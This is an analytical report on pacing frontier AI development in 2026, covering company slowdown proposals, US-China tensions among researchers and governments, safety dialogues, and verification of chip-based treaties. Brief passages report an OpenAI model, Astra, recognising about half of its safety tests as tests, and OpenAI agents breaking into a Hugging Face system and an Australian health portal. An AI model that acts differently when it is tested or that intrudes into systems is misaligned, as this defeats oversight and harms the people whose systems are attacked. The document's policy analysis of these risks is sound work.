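In late November OpenAI proposed measuring the pace by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. As thezvi reports in *AI #196*, it published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Companies could compare these figures, but a model can become much more dangerous through later training or better software without predicting ordinary text any better.

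On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next large model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and the company was moving dozens of engineers into safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued. He also called for a federal law that would require risk assessments before each new training run and let a regulator block a dangerous model. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman responded by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system could become.

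By early December, one company had accepted a short delay and several had agreed to more inspection. The US government had not agreed to build the tools for pacing, and Amodei now thought voluntary measures were not enough.

### Commercial motives

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company in the lead might welcome rules that held its rivals back.

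Other critics worry about small companies. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes sceptics who think talk of disaster distracts from present harms and could produce rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI" was the biggest danger. Some signatories shared this fear, as Drago's and Krisciunas's comments show.

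The commercial explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any behaviour. A leading company that supports a slowdown may want to protect its position, and a trailing company that supports one, as Musk's did, may want time to catch up. The order of events is slightly more informative. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and announced its training delay eleven days later. If Amodei had talked about safety only to attract investors, he would have had less reason to accept a costly delay after they had paid. But a six-week delay is a small sacrifice for a company in such a strong position, and a reputation for caution may be good for business.

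Karpf's objection, that an executive should not decide how fast his competitors may go, applies even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei's November call for a law partly addresses this, since elected representatives and a regulator would then set the rules. He would still have a great deal of influence over those rules, because Congress would need people from the companies to explain the technology.

The commercial explanation is weaker for ordinary staff. Most of them had nothing to gain from signing, and their shares would be worth less if pacing reduced their company's growth. Anthropic's high proportion of signatures could reflect its commercial position, but the company has also recruited people who worry about AI risk since its founding.

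### Pacing and an American lead

Amodei had argued for years that democracies must stay ahead in AI. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching some American models, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended American limits on selling advanced chips to China. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in developing AI. The next month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions were far too slow to keep up with the technology. The Decoder describes his remedy as a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them.

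In September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still wanted limits on chip exports, along with better protection against model theft and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. He believed a coordinated strategy could gain time without giving up the American lead.

The two goals can fit together, because a country that is further ahead can wait longer without losing its lead. But if American companies delay a certain level of capability to do more safety research while Chinese companies continue at full speed, each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month. The lead might shrink by less than that, because Chinese developers who depend on copying American models would slow down as well. Even so, to gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for, the United States would need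 either a very large lead or some agreement with China.

Critics attack the combination from both directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who had just warned that companies might lose control of their own systems. He could answer that an authoritarian government with a controllable AI would be terrible too, but that doesn't tell governments how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

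Amodei's language may also make his third step harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger" and suggests talking about the dangers both sides share. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies cannot manage them alone, and it wants the United Nations to start work on verification.

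Amodei defends national loyalty on cosmopolitan grounds. He thinks the whole world would be better off if democracies led, much as many refugee physicists thought it would be better off if the Americans got the bomb before Hitler. The July letter does not commit its signatories to this position.

### Why they keep building

Many signatories were speeding up the progress that worried them. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early training of Anthropic's models, wrote in his comment on the letter that the models were doing more of this work every month, and that the resulting acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

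Their usual answer was that stopping alone would not help. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that slowing down would give the world badly needed time, but that no company or country was willing to stop on its own. Amodei adds that if careful companies did not build AI, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would get it first. He hopes that a successful, careful company will push its competitors to be careful too.

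In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes the pressure behind this answer. A company that holds back a model may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks over the hacking abilities of its new model, Astra. Testers then said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests, but OpenAI released it anyway.

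Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. If the comparison is right, a promise to slow down is worthless without inspection and penalties. Some signatories, including Schulman and Google's Jeff Klingner, were more hopeful. They valued the letter because it would show people at every company that the others were worried too. That would help a great deal if each company were willing to slow down once it trusted the rest to do the same. Amodei's evaluators would be useful in either case, since they could show whether a company was keeping its word.

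The answer is convincing about long pauses but less so about short ones. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay show that a leading company can slow down for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals or Washington. The argument also applies more to companies than to their staff. An engineer who thinks the race is reckless can leave even if the company can't stop, although the company will probably replace them and lose one of its more cautious employees. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, resigned in September and publicly warned about the danger. Alberto credits his resignation with helping the subject reach a much wider audience, shortly before Amodei published his essay.

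## AI researchers between the United States and China

A large share of the people who build AI in the United States grew up in China. Both governments treat AI as a contest between their countries, and both pressure researchers whose careers span the two. A few scientists from both countries meet in private to discuss the dangers of AI, and the governments have had their own dialogue since September 2026.

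### Where researchers train and work

MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. It treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field and used the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for nationality.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
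| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

At American institutions in 2022, researchers with a Chinese first degree slightly outnumbered those with an American one, by 38 per cent to 37. The United States had a larger lead as a place of work among the top 2 per cent of researchers, 57 per cent of whom worked there and 12 per cent in China. These figures are four years old and describe researchers who publish at conferences. Frontier AI companies do not publish much of their best work, so their staff may have a rather different mix of backgrounds.

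The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed up on 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American universities or companies. This is good evidence that established researchers stayed through several years of worsening relations, but we can't infer from it what new graduates are choosing. A Hoover Institution study of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, so a Chinese company can now compete near the frontier with people trained at home.

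Some researchers do return to China. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the large Chinese internet company Tencent. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) quotes him as saying his personal goal was to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China, meaning one working towards AI at or above human level. Chinese companies had mostly concentrated on practical applications, but recruits like Yao are bringing Silicon Valley's ambitions with them.

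### Pressure from both governments

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at American request in 2018. Other reports that spring claimed DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the sale. Most of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Beijing has published no general travel rule for AI staff, so it is hard to know how many people the restrictions affect.

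American restrictions are easier to document because most are public. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, and ended it after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics accused the program of bias. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the main work visa for foreign engineers, regardless of nationality.

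Companies have added their own restrictions. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and recruits more closely because they feared Chinese spying. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to any company more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever it was based.

The open conferences have come under pressure too. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they could not accept papers from institutions on several American sanctions lists, which would have excluded researchers at some of China's largest technology companies. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. Within days the organisers replaced the rule with a much narrower restriction and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. Chinese researchers had some power because the conference would have lost a large part of its authors in a boycott.

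Chinese citizens at American companies may fail a security check at work because they have relatives in China, and Chinese officials may regard them as people with useful knowledge. Many work for executives who say publicly that democracies must stay ahead of China.

### Leaving over a company's view of China

At least one researcher has publicly given this as a reason for resigning. Yao Shunyu (not the Yao at Tencent, whose name ends in a different Chinese character) was a physicist before he joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do research for its Claude models. He left for Google DeepMind in September 2025. 51.ca's *“强烈反对”公司反华言论,姚顺宇宣布跳槽* reproduces the post in which he explained why.

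Yao wrote that about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving was that "I strongly disagree with the anti-china statements Anthropic has made". He objected above all to a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation", probably meaning the new sales restrictions Anthropic had published two weeks before he left. He thought most of the company's staff would disagree with such a statement. The other 60 per cent concerned internal matters that he said he could not describe.

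News reports tended to present the dispute over China as his whole reason for leaving Anthropic, although he estimated that it was the smaller part. He moved to another American company and still recommended Anthropic as a place for physicists to start in AI. His post does not make clear whether he was defending his country or objecting to any company that divides the world into friends and enemies.

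Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a weaker example. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. But he named OpenAI before China, and his main complaint was that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners on safety, though he had not seen Anthropic do so. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he was not leaving for the money.

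### Theft, warnings and open release

The best-documented case of AI theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's statements on his indictment and trial, he started copying confidential files in May 2022 and uploaded more than a thousand of them to a personal account over the following year. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of the chips into a supercomputer for training models.

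A few weeks after he began, a Beijing company offered him the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, while still working for Google. He told potential investors that the company only needed to copy Google's platform and improve on it. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so he would appear to be at work.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure that matched the international level. His lawyers argued that the documents were not secret because thousands of Google employees could open them.

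Ding may have meant what he wrote in the application, but it was also what the programme's officials would have wanted to read. His pitch to investors is better evidence of his motive, since he stood to make a great deal of money. Neither document suggests a cosmopolitan motive, and his lawyers did not claim one. No defendant in any publicly known AI theft case appears to have said, as May and Hall did of atomic secrets, that he acted for mankind or to prevent a monopoly. But people who leak successfully for such reasons may, like Hall, never come to trial.

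The nearest thing to a leak to the whole world happened in March 2023, about a week after Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, when an anonymous person posted them on a public forum. This differed from spying for one government because anyone could download them. It is impossible to say whether the leaker acted out of principle or mischief.

A whistleblower discloses what a company is doing and has no need to hand over its technology. Whistleblowers can also act out of national loyalty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he warned OpenAI's board in a 2023 memo that the company's defences against theft by foreign governments, particularly China's, were far too weak. OpenAI dismissed him the next year for allegedly leaking information. He disputes the allegation and believes he was dismissed partly because of the memo. OpenAI denies that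 the memo was a reason.

Researchers who think AI should belong to everyone can also join a company that gives its models away. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, under a licence that allows almost any use. Such a release is lawful because the company owns what it publishes, and a rival government learns no more from it than anyone else. It may still be dangerous, since nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be useful for attacks. Open release can also serve national rather than internationalist aims. The American government's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models partly because it wanted the world to build on American ones, and Chinese companies gain influence abroad by releasing theirs.

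### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from both countries have discussed the most serious dangers of AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum helps run. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in 2023. Bengio works in Canada, Russell in the United States, and Yao and Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, joined later. Xue Lan, who has chaired a Chinese government expert committee on AI governance, has also taken part.

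| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of models above a certain capability; developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
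| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers before release, red lines that states can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |

The participants in Beijing had the physicists in mind when they wrote that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and that humanity needed to coordinate again. Like the Pugwash meetings, the dialogues are private, and their Chinese members include government advisers. The scientists publish a fairly specific list of demands after each meeting, which the early Pugwash participants did not do.

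Effects of the dialogues are harder to find. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies, one of them Chinese (Zhipu AI), promised at a summit in Seoul to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. But Anthropic had published thresholds of this kind the previous September, before the first dialogue. The influence may be easier to see in China. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped to organise that month's dialogue, published a risk framework with red lines of its own. But the same people were drafting both documents, so it is unclear whether the meeting changed their minds or gave them another place to publish what they already thought.

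No government has adopted the Beijing red lines as binding rules. The red line on self-improvement is also looser than it sounds, because a company could let AI do most of its research and still claim to respect it, as long as managers approved each step.

### The laureates' assembly of July 2026

Pugwash was an organising partner of an assembly on AI and nuclear war held from 14 to 16 July 2026, mostly at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* lists Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders, representatives of AI companies and AI workers among the participants. They spent two days on subjects such as AI in nuclear command systems and the risk of war escalating at "machine speed".

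On the third day the assembly launched the Rome Declaration, which sets out six principles. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen laureates signed it. They called the AI race as dangerous as the nuclear one and wrote that security "cannot rest indefinitely upon the reality of mutual destruction". This position is close to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and very different from the theory of deterrence that Pugwash's American members taught their Soviet colleagues in the 1960s. The assembly also wanted to mobilise the public, which the private conferences had never done well.

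The declaration is too recent to judge. It deals mainly with AI in states' military and nuclear systems, so it is only partly relevant to a researcher deciding how fast a company should improve its models. *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared twelve days later, addresses that question directly but does not refer to the assembly.

### Chinese answers to the calls for pacing

Amodei's September essay asked for an agreement with authoritarian governments while calling for tighter limits on chip sales to China. The essay got a hostile reception in China, but the official response was milder. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the two governments' dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that he wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global system and relations with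 the United States based on respect, fairness and equality. He neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

The insistence on the United Nations matters because Amodei wanted democracies to agree among themselves first and bring in their rivals later, which would leave China accepting rules that others had written. At the United Nations, China would have a say from the start and could count on support from many countries that also feel left out.

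Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai examined an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause, which they fairly described as a conditional pause that companies would have to make together. They concluded that it could work only if the United States and China both took part and could check on each other. But they also discussed how Anthropic had long been constructing an "AI safety narrative", which suggests that they saw the proposal partly as a way for the company to position itself. American critics such as Karpf have made a similar complaint.

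China also has a practical reason to hesitate. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead, and the limits on chips would continue to hold China back. A Chinese official might well fear uncontrolled AI and still think this a bad deal.

The Beijing red lines are the best evidence that leading Chinese scientists share the concern behind the July letter. More than two years before American staff warned about automated AI research, Yao and Zhang signed a statement that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval. Their signatures do not bind their government or commit them to any particular speed limit.

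### The US–China dialogue

The governments' dialogue began separately from these appeals. In May 2026, around the time of Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that there would be formal talks on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. In New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

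China's commerce ministry called that month's talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had already held official talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The new dialogue has more senior leaders, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, but both deal mainly with trade.

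At a summit in Washington the same week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text refers to AI. China's foreign ministry continued to use the term AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry said it "respects the US side's wording".

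The channel would be useful in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, Beijing might have assumed that the American government was responsible. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. He says the two governments must then agree on how bad an incident has to be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to run the channel. A government that warned its rival might also reveal what its own models can do, so Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

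Bessent described a wider agenda in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the part of the dialogue closest to what the AI company staff had asked for, because governments that want to limit dangerous models need a shared way of recognising them. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri also argued, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. But exchanging testing methods does not oblige anyone to delay a model that fails the tests.

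Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which Xi told Trump only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, or how it would know whether the other was keeping its word.

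Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He apparently saw no conflict between this and the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allowed, because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

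*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese newspaper site udn, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of talks. Public reports do not make clear whether the meeting took place. By early December neither government had announced that the incident channel was working, and no public agreement between them limited how fast either country could develop AI.

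## Which arguments carry over to AI researchers

Atomic scientists and AI researchers have used many of the same arguments under very different conditions. Before drawing lessons from the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe listed the ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. They wrote in 2021, and some of their entries need updating. These differences matter most to the people doing the work:

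| | Nuclear weapons in the 1940s | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Governments, which paid for the work and owned the results | Mostly private companies, which compete for staff and investors |
| Secrecy | Basic physics public, but designs and plants secret by law | Much basic research public, but the leading American companies guard their best methods and models |
| Spread | A few sites and no civilian market | In use throughout the economy, with strong developers in several countries |
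| Verification | Tests leave radioactive dust, and the plants are huge | Large data centres are visible, but the programs running in them are not |
| Visible danger | Two destroyed cities | Hacking incidents, while the worst dangers are still forecasts |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious point at which more capability stops being useful |
| Pressure | War with Germany and Japan, then rivalry with the Soviet Union | Competition for customers and investors, and rivalry with China |

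In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as broadly held and public, with lower barriers to entry than atomic energy. This is less true of frontier AI now. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which records a meeting of more than 60 specialists, puts investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, apparently in today's money. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that the interests of the great powers in 2021 were less sharply opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. That looks a little optimistic after several rounds of chip controls.

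Szilard could address his petition to President Truman, who alone could stop the bomb from being used, whereas an AI researcher who wants the whole field to slow down has to persuade an employer, its competitors and at least two governments.

### The case for and against the analogy

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the atomic case because the country with the monopoly seriously discussed giving it up, which almost never happens. They warn that it is a single case, in which one large accident could have changed the outcome. They therefore try to learn more from how people made decisions in 1946 than from the failure of the talks.

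Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons finds one use for the comparison, as a warning about giving one person enormous power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from a model comes later, through the many people who misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

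Several people at the Federation's meeting also objected to the Manhattan Project comparison. They pointed out that the US government is not the main builder of AI and cannot manage the danger through central control and secrecy. The wartime project also had a clear end point, a bomb that either exploded or did not, whereas AI companies expect to follow each model with a better one.

These are good reasons not to copy the institutions of the 1940s, but they are weaker objections to the scientists' arguments. Each argument can be sound for AI if its premises are true of AI.

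### A lead cannot last, so negotiate early

Bohr and the Franck committee wanted the United States to negotiate while it was ahead, because they expected its lead to be short and a late offer to look like coercion. They were right that the lead would be short, but nobody made Stalin a serious early offer, so their claim about timing was never tested.

The American lead in AI is much shorter and is clearly not a monopoly. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In late September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the general index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its newest model, then the highest score for any open-weight model. The gap in points does not convert neatly into months.

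Some people who think the race with China is real expect the American lead to widen. Feith (2026) argued to a Senate committee that frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale and that China lacks the chips. By his figures, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

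Groves made the same kind of argument in 1948, a year before the first Soviet atomic test. He wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry to copy the Manhattan Project, and called it "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Feith has far better evidence, since anyone can test a chip. But he is measuring an input to AI, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, partly by renting them abroad and by training on the outputs of American models. The shortage probably slows them down much less than one would expect from the production figures.

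Feith and his allies have a stronger case when they say that a rival exists. Belfield's warning about imaginary races fits Germany in 1943 better than it fits China now, where companies publish strong models every few months. The Chinese government's goal is less clear. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming at AGI. Some Chinese companies are, so the race may be real between companies but partly imaginary between governments.

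The premise that a lead will shrink could fail for AI in a way that it could not for the bomb in 1945. Owning a bomb did not help physicists design the next one, but a good enough AI model can speed up the research that produces its successor. A lead of a few months might then grow. In that case, China would have a strong reason to want an agreement soon, and the United States would have less reason to offer one.

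A short lead also makes the follower less willing to freeze the present order, as China would be if it believed it could catch up. Bohr, by contrast, was thinking of a rival that had barely started.

The argument still applies well to AI as a case for talking now. On present evidence, the United States would gain little by waiting, and Bohr's proposed first step, asking the other side what it would do, has almost no downside. The argument gives much less reason to expect early talks to succeed.

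### First use and later trust

Franck's committee believed that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. This argument assumes that a new technology has a recognisable first use, that rivals judge a country's intentions by that use, and that distrust is the main obstacle to an agreement. Stalin seems to have cared much more about who owned the bomb than about how the Americans had first used it.

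AI fits the argument even less well. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". Models improve step by step while companies and armies adopt them, much as they adopted electricity or aviation. If a company built something vastly more capable than people, the rest of the world might not find out at once. An AI researcher therefore has no single decision to oppose like the one the Chicago scientists faced in the summer of 1945.

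Anthropic's handling of Mythos in 2026 may be the nearest thing to the harmless demonstration that Franck wanted. The company announced that the model was very good at hacking and kept it from the public so that criminals could not exploit it. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Mythos had drawn attention to the threat from AI hacking by the time Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors". The order of events suggests that showing a dangerous capability without using it can help to start talks, but the evidence is weak because both governments had other reasons to meet.

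A company's first serious accident abroad may shape later agreements more than its first deliberate use of a model. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The government affected may be unable to tell which has happened. An OpenAI agent broke into a health portal run by the government of Australia, an American ally. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have learned a great deal about whether to believe later American promises from how quickly and honestly the Americans explained the break-in.

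The argument as Franck's committee stated it therefore carries over only weakly. Early conduct can still matter, particularly how companies and governments report their mistakes, but the Chinese government complains far more about being denied chips than about how Americans use their models.

### Controlling chips instead of uranium

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own all uranium, because every bomb had to start with it. Governments never tried the scheme because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give up what first.

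Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, so several groups have drafted what amounts to a Baruch Plan for AI, with chips in place of uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is one of the most detailed. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the treaty would forbid training new models on even that scale. It would also gather chips into monitored buildings and track where AI researchers work.

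Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared this draft with seven other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. They work for an advocacy group, the Existential Risk Observatory, but they are frank about where such plans fail. Four of the eight proposals set limits on training, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand.

Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the special memory the processors need. In 1946 geologists would have had to search the whole Soviet Union for ore, whereas inspectors today could watch a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect anyone to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

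The chips that already exist are a harder problem. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They have matched only 15 per cent to particular sites, though they looked only for the largest buildings. Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, and none below that.

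The size of a hidden site determines how long cheating would take. The example below assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of the maximum for Nvidia's H100, a common chip from 2022.

| Hidden chips | What a searcher would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | About 10 months | About 800 years |
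| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hotel or hospital | About a month | About 80 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | About 3 days | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | About 7 hours | About 10 months |

A treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ operations would be fairly easy to enforce, because anyone breaking it would need a very large site for most of a year. A limit of 10²⁴ would be close to unenforceable against a government that had kept back a thousand chips. Each year, better methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a limit that is safe today will have to fall, and inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

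Panda argues that "fissile material is not compute". He points out that physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors know what quantity to worry about. Nobody can name the equivalent amount of computing, because data and training methods also affect what an AI system can do.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would also have to know what people were doing with the chips they had found. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check:

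1. security features inside the chips that record what they do
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals
4. protected channels for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. ordinary intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think a government could probably get around the three technical methods until engineers solve a long list of open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could start much sooner. All six methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they might miss a thousand hidden chips.

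Their approach could ease a problem that inspection posed in 1946, when a survey of Soviet mines would have given American bombers a list of targets. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest AI data centres are, so a government would lose little by declaring them. It would worry more about inspectors stealing its models. Baker and colleagues want devices that can confirm a developer has followed a rule without revealing the model to anyone. If these work, an agreement could be strict enough to catch cheating and still be safe for governments to accept. Engineers have yet to build or test many of these devices.

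Governments can make verification easier or harder in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises them not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where foreign inspectors would have little access. A new Manhattan Project would very likely put them there. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts the idea of a central American project but proposes a separate team, with a contract for Nvidia, to develop ways of verifying a treaty.

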